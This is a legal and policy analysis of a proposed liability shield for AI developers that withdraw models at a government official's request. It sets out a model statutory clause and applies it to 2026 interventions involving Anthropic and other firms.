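The shield should not bar claims by people the model injured before it was withdrawn, because those claims don't arise from the withdrawal. It is harder to decide whether to bar a claim by a patient who is harmed while the model is off. Barring it would reassure developers but remove a reason to warn hospitals before the model stops. The shield can allow physical injury claims, because the patient would still have to prove negligence and the official's request would help the developer's defence. It can also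 allow securities claims, because they concern what the company told investors.

Even a shield limited to customers' claims could make developers less careful. If a company rushed out a model with weak safeguards and the government asked it to withdraw the model a week later, the shield would spare the company some of the cost of its carelessness. In the earlier example, an 18-day withdrawal on request would cost the developer $72 million in lost profit and about $30 million in customer claims. A full shield would remove the $30 million, a little under a third of the total, but the developer would still lose the profit and be liable to anyone the model injured. Most of the incentive to be careful would therefore remain.

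A law could shield developers only if they meet certain conditions. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would have given developers a conditional liability shield and required them to disclose information about how they train their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). In an emergency law, however, every condition gives a customer's lawyer something to dispute before the judge can dismiss the case. It seems better to deny protection only for serious misconduct, such as hiding a known danger from the government or using a request as a pretext to drop unprofitable customers.

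The exception for collusion should be worded so that a developer that discovers a danger can report it and ask for a written request without losing its protection, as a seller can under the ordinary contract rules. A plain good-faith test would give every plaintiff access to executives' emails. The customer should instead have to state specific facts in its complaint and later prove them by clear and convincing evidence, as the July FRONTIER Act would require of people who sue auditors. Some customers with good claims would lose under this rule because the proof is in documents they can't yet see.

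### Who should pay for the lost service

The strongest objection to immunity is that it leaves the loss with customers. The law could require the developer to refund customers for the days when the model was off, but this could cost the developer more than having no shield, because most customers would not bother to pursue a refund through arbitration today, while many would accept one required by law. In the earlier example, refunding all 5,000 customers would cost about $16.4 million a day, or $296 million over 18 days, roughly ten times what the developer expected to pay without a shield.

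A refund duty could therefore cancel the shield's effect on compliance. If the duty applies to both requests and orders, the developer owes the same refunds after the order arrives whether or not it agreed early. In the example of the doubtful danger, the order takes two days to arrive, so only the refunds for those two days affect the developer's decision. The table shows the result in millions of dollars.

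| | No shield | Immunity without refunds | Developer pays refunds | Government pays refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two days' lost profit | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Extra customer claims | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two days' refunds | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| **Cost of agreeing at once** | **33** | **8** | **41** | **8** |
| **Cost of waiting** | **12** | **12** | **12** | **12** |
| Cheaper choice | Wait | Agree | Wait | Agree |

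If the developer has to pay, agreeing early costs it less than waiting only when fewer than about one in eight customers ask for a refund. When the danger is grave, the developer should agree at once under all four arrangements, because waiting would cost it $112 million. Who pays therefore affects compliance most when the evidence is weak, which is also when the public has the least reason to want a hasty shutdown.

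Having the government pay for refunds would give officials an incentive to keep withdrawals short. The strength of that incentive depends on which budget the money comes from. Officials might hesitate in a real emergency if their department had to find $16 million a day from its own funds, but they might not notice the cost if they could draw on the general Treasury. Congress could start charging the department after the first week, when officials have had time to check the evidence.

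Under an indemnity, customers would keep their right to sue and the government would repay the developer. This would be fairer to customers than immunity and would affect the developer's decision in much the same way, provided the developer trusts the government to pay. After *Hercules*, the developer would need an express promise from an official with legal authority to make one. The developer would still have to defend each claim, and it would have little reason to bargain hard over a settlement that taxpayers would fund.

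The government can also take the company's place as defendant. In 1976, manufacturers would not supply swine flu vaccine for a national campaign because insurers refused to cover them, so Congress required people to bring injury claims against the United States instead, and thousands did. This arrangement spares the company the cost of defending itself, but government lawyers then have to oppose citizens who did what officials had asked.

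A compensation fund could pay customers directly, without a lawsuit, and could pay more than a refund, which covers very little of a serious loss. If the billing company pays the average fee, a refund for three weeks is worth about $69,000, against losses of $10 million. But if one customer in a hundred lost that much, the fund would need $500 million. Someone would also have to check how many sales each customer lost, and the slow progress of the PREP Act fund suggests that this could take years.

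If Congress provided no compensation, customers could not count on the Constitution to require it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's output during the First World War, and a customer lost the benefit of a contract to buy steel below the market price. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, and therefore owed the customer nothing.

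Giving the developer immunity and having the government refund its customers seems the best compromise. Customers would get back the price of the service they lost, and the refunds would be cheap to administer because the developer knows what each customer paid. Customers would not be compensated for lost profits, but the companies' standard contracts already exclude liability for those.

### Dismissal, state law, antitrust and expiry

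To dismiss a case quickly, a judge needs reliable proof of the request. Section 802 let the Attorney General decide whether to provide it. A better rule would let the developer itself file the official's written confirmation. The department could tell the court if the document was forged, but could not withdraw the protection merely because it had changed its mind. Any secrets about the danger could go in a classified annex, so that the developer would still have a document it could show a judge.

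The rule must also bind arbitrators, who would hear most business customers' claims. The statute that shielded telephone companies barred civil actions in court, and an AI shield copied from it might not cover claims in arbitration.

Preemption is a political problem as well as a legal one. States worry that federal AI laws will stop them from regulating, and the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare leave stronger state laws in place. A withdrawal shield could leave those laws alone too, but it would have to override contracts and the state law that enforces them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft with a general override of state AI laws, which might not be enough because contract law isn't an AI law. The Constitution expressly forbids states, but not Congress, to impair contracts. The shield would still be legally safer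 if it applied only to withdrawals after its enactment, so that customers could buy insurance or arrange a backup.

The shield should not cancel a developer's promise to supply an earlier version of a model as a backup, because supplying an older, safer model doesn't conflict with a request to withdraw the new one. The Kill Switch Act directs regulators to consider moving operations that depend on a withdrawn model to an earlier version, and a hospital might well pay extra for a guarantee of one.

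Congress could leave antitrust to section 708, which already covers joint plans but works too slowly to be used in a single evening. A broad new exemption would be faster, but it would let competitors agree on when to resume sales. A narrower rule would state that developers do not form an agreement merely by accepting similar requests from the same official. It would add little to existing law, but it could help a company win early dismissal of a suit in which its customers could recover three times their losses.

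An expiry date would force Congress to check how officials had used the shield, and five years would be long enough to produce a record of that use. However, an unrelated dispute can cause a useful law to lapse, as the 2015 Act shows. Congress could reduce that danger by ending only the officials' power to make new requests, while keeping the protection for every withdrawal that began before the expiry date.

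That record depends on publication. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would notify Congress of each order within three days but would not have to publish a provisional order that lapsed, so a model could be off for 45 days without the public seeing the order. For requests, officials could publish the confirmation within 30 days of the model's return, with redactions for security. They should report refusals only as a total, because naming a company would pressure it to agree next time. With so few large developers, though, readers may still guess which one refused.

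### A model clause

> **Protection for emergency withdrawals**
>
> (a) *Request.* The Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary of Homeland Security, or a Senate-confirmed deputy designated by either may ask a developer to withdraw a deployed AI model, wholly or partly, if the official finds that the model creates a serious and immediate danger to life, critical infrastructure or national security. A request may not single out a customer by name.
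>
> (b) *Form.* The official may make the request orally but must confirm it in writing within 24 hours. In the confirmation, the official must identify the model, describe the danger, ask for no more than the danger requires, state that the developer may refuse, and disclose any consequence of refusal that an official has mentioned. The official must also set an end date within seven days of the request, and may renew the request once, for up to seven days. No agency may penalise a refusal.
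>
> (c) *Protection.* Despite any contract or other law, no one may recover in any court or arbitration for loss of access to a model that a developer withdrew because of a request under this section or an order under federal law, even if the request or order later proves invalid. This protection extends to resellers and businesses that depend on the model, and it applies to any wider withdrawal that the developer could not reasonably avoid. If the official does not confirm an oral request, the protection lasts 24 hours.
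>
> (d) *Exceptions.* Subsection (c) does not bar claims for death or physical injury, securities claims, refunds under subsection (e), or claims for breach of a promise to supply a substitute. It does not protect a developer if the claimant proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that the developer knew the request was not genuine, concealed the danger, or used the request as a pretext. Reporting a danger or asking for a written request is not a pretext.
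>
> (e) *Refunds.* If a customer asks, the developer must refund the customer's prepaid charges for the period of the withdrawal. The Treasury must reimburse the developer.
>
> (f) *Dismissal.* A court or arbitrator must promptly dismiss a barred claim when the developer files the written confirmation or order, and may not allow discovery before deciding whether to dismiss.
>
> (g) *Competitors.* Compliance by several developers with separate requests is not evidence of an agreement among them. This section does not protect discussions of prices, customers or the date on which sales resume.
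>
> (h) *Review.* A developer, or a user who has lost access, may ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to set aside a request.
>
> (i) *Reporting and expiry.* The official must notify Congress within three days and publish the confirmation, with necessary redactions, within 30 days after the withdrawal ends. The power to make requests expires after five years, but protection for earlier withdrawals continues.

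Subsection (a) forbids requests about a named customer because one official's suspicion could otherwise end a company's contract and its right to sue. A developer can still block an attacker's account under its ordinary terms of service, and the government can use an order or sanctions law against a particular firm.

The word "because" in subsection (c) requires the developer to show that the request caused the withdrawal, so a company that had already decided to retire the model would not qualify. The words "notwithstanding any contract" reverse the choice Congress made in the 2015 Act. Without them, the clause would not block contract claims by customers, which are the main claims it is meant to cover.

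If a customer has pleaded specific facts about concealment, the case would go ahead despite the bar on discovery in subsection (f), and the developer might face a long dispute. If an official never confirms the call, the developer has no document to file, so it would have to prove the request in the ordinary way with its email to the duty desk.

Subsection (e) would need an appropriation. Congress could provide a permanent one, as it does for most court judgments against the government, so that refunds would not depend on the next spending bill.

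### The clause applied to the events of 2026

The clause covers the evening call if the official is one of the four or is passing on a request from one of them. The developer calls the duty desk, emails a summary and switches the model off. The confirmation must arrive by eight the next evening. The developer is protected for seven days, or fourteen if the official renews the request. After that, it needs an order to stay protected. If no order comes and it leaves the model off for a third week, the billing company can sue over that week.

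Four of the year's actual interventions produce mixed results.

| Intervention | Result under the clause |
|---|---|
| The June 12 order to Anthropic | Protection for withdrawing both models from all users |
| The telephone call earlier that day | Protection only if a named official made or authorised the request |
| The reported request to cut off a telecommunications firm | No protection, because the request singled out a customer |
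| The request to limit GPT-5.6 | No protection, because the model was not yet deployed |

The June order would easily meet the shield's conditions. The Secretary of Commerce signed it, and the rule on wider withdrawals would cover Anthropic's American customers because the company could not screen users by nationality. Doubts about the order's legality would not affect the shield. Legion could still have sued the government, and Anthropic's customers could have claimed small refunds at the Treasury's expense.

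Protection for requests would have made little difference to the earlier telephone call. If Anthropic had switched the models off when the reported deadline passed, that protection would have mattered for less than three hours before the written order arrived. The company said it objected to the evidence, and a liability shield can't resolve that objection. The duty to describe the danger in writing might have helped, but 24 hours is a long time to wait for the description.

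The case of the telecommunications firm shows the drawback of excluding named customers. Anthropic reportedly agreed quickly without a shield, and under the clause it would have to rely on its contract again. That would be awkward if the government had strong evidence linking the firm to Chinese intelligence, but it seems preferable to letting a foreign company lose its rights because of an anonymous suspicion.

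### Claims in foreign courts

An American immunity does not bind courts in other countries. If the contract chose California law, a foreign judge might apply the immunity as part of that law. A judge applying Irish or English law would ask whether that law excused the developer. Consumers in the EU and the UK also keep rights that a contract can't remove. An American order would help the developer more than a request, because EU rules on contracts let a court take account of a law that makes performance illegal in the country where it was due to take place, and a request doesn't make performance illegal.

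Congress could bar American courts from enforcing foreign judgments over AI withdrawals, as it did in 2010 for foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards. This would protect a developer's assets in California, but a German customer could still collect from the developer's European subsidiary if that subsidiary had signed the contract. The rule might also annoy governments whose help American officials would want in the next emergency.

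Indemnity works better abroad, because the Treasury can reimburse a developer wherever it loses a case. Congress could amend subsection (e) to cover foreign refunds and judgments up to the price of the lost service. Some members would surely object to making U.S. taxpayers compensate foreign customers for a U.S. government decision. Without that amendment, the developer would have to protect itself through its foreign contracts, by listing government requests as a ground for suspension and promising refunds in advance. If its contracts lacked these terms, its lawyers might advise it to switch the model off in the United States first and ask for an order before doing so in Europe. In the meantime, any attacker with a European account could still use the model.
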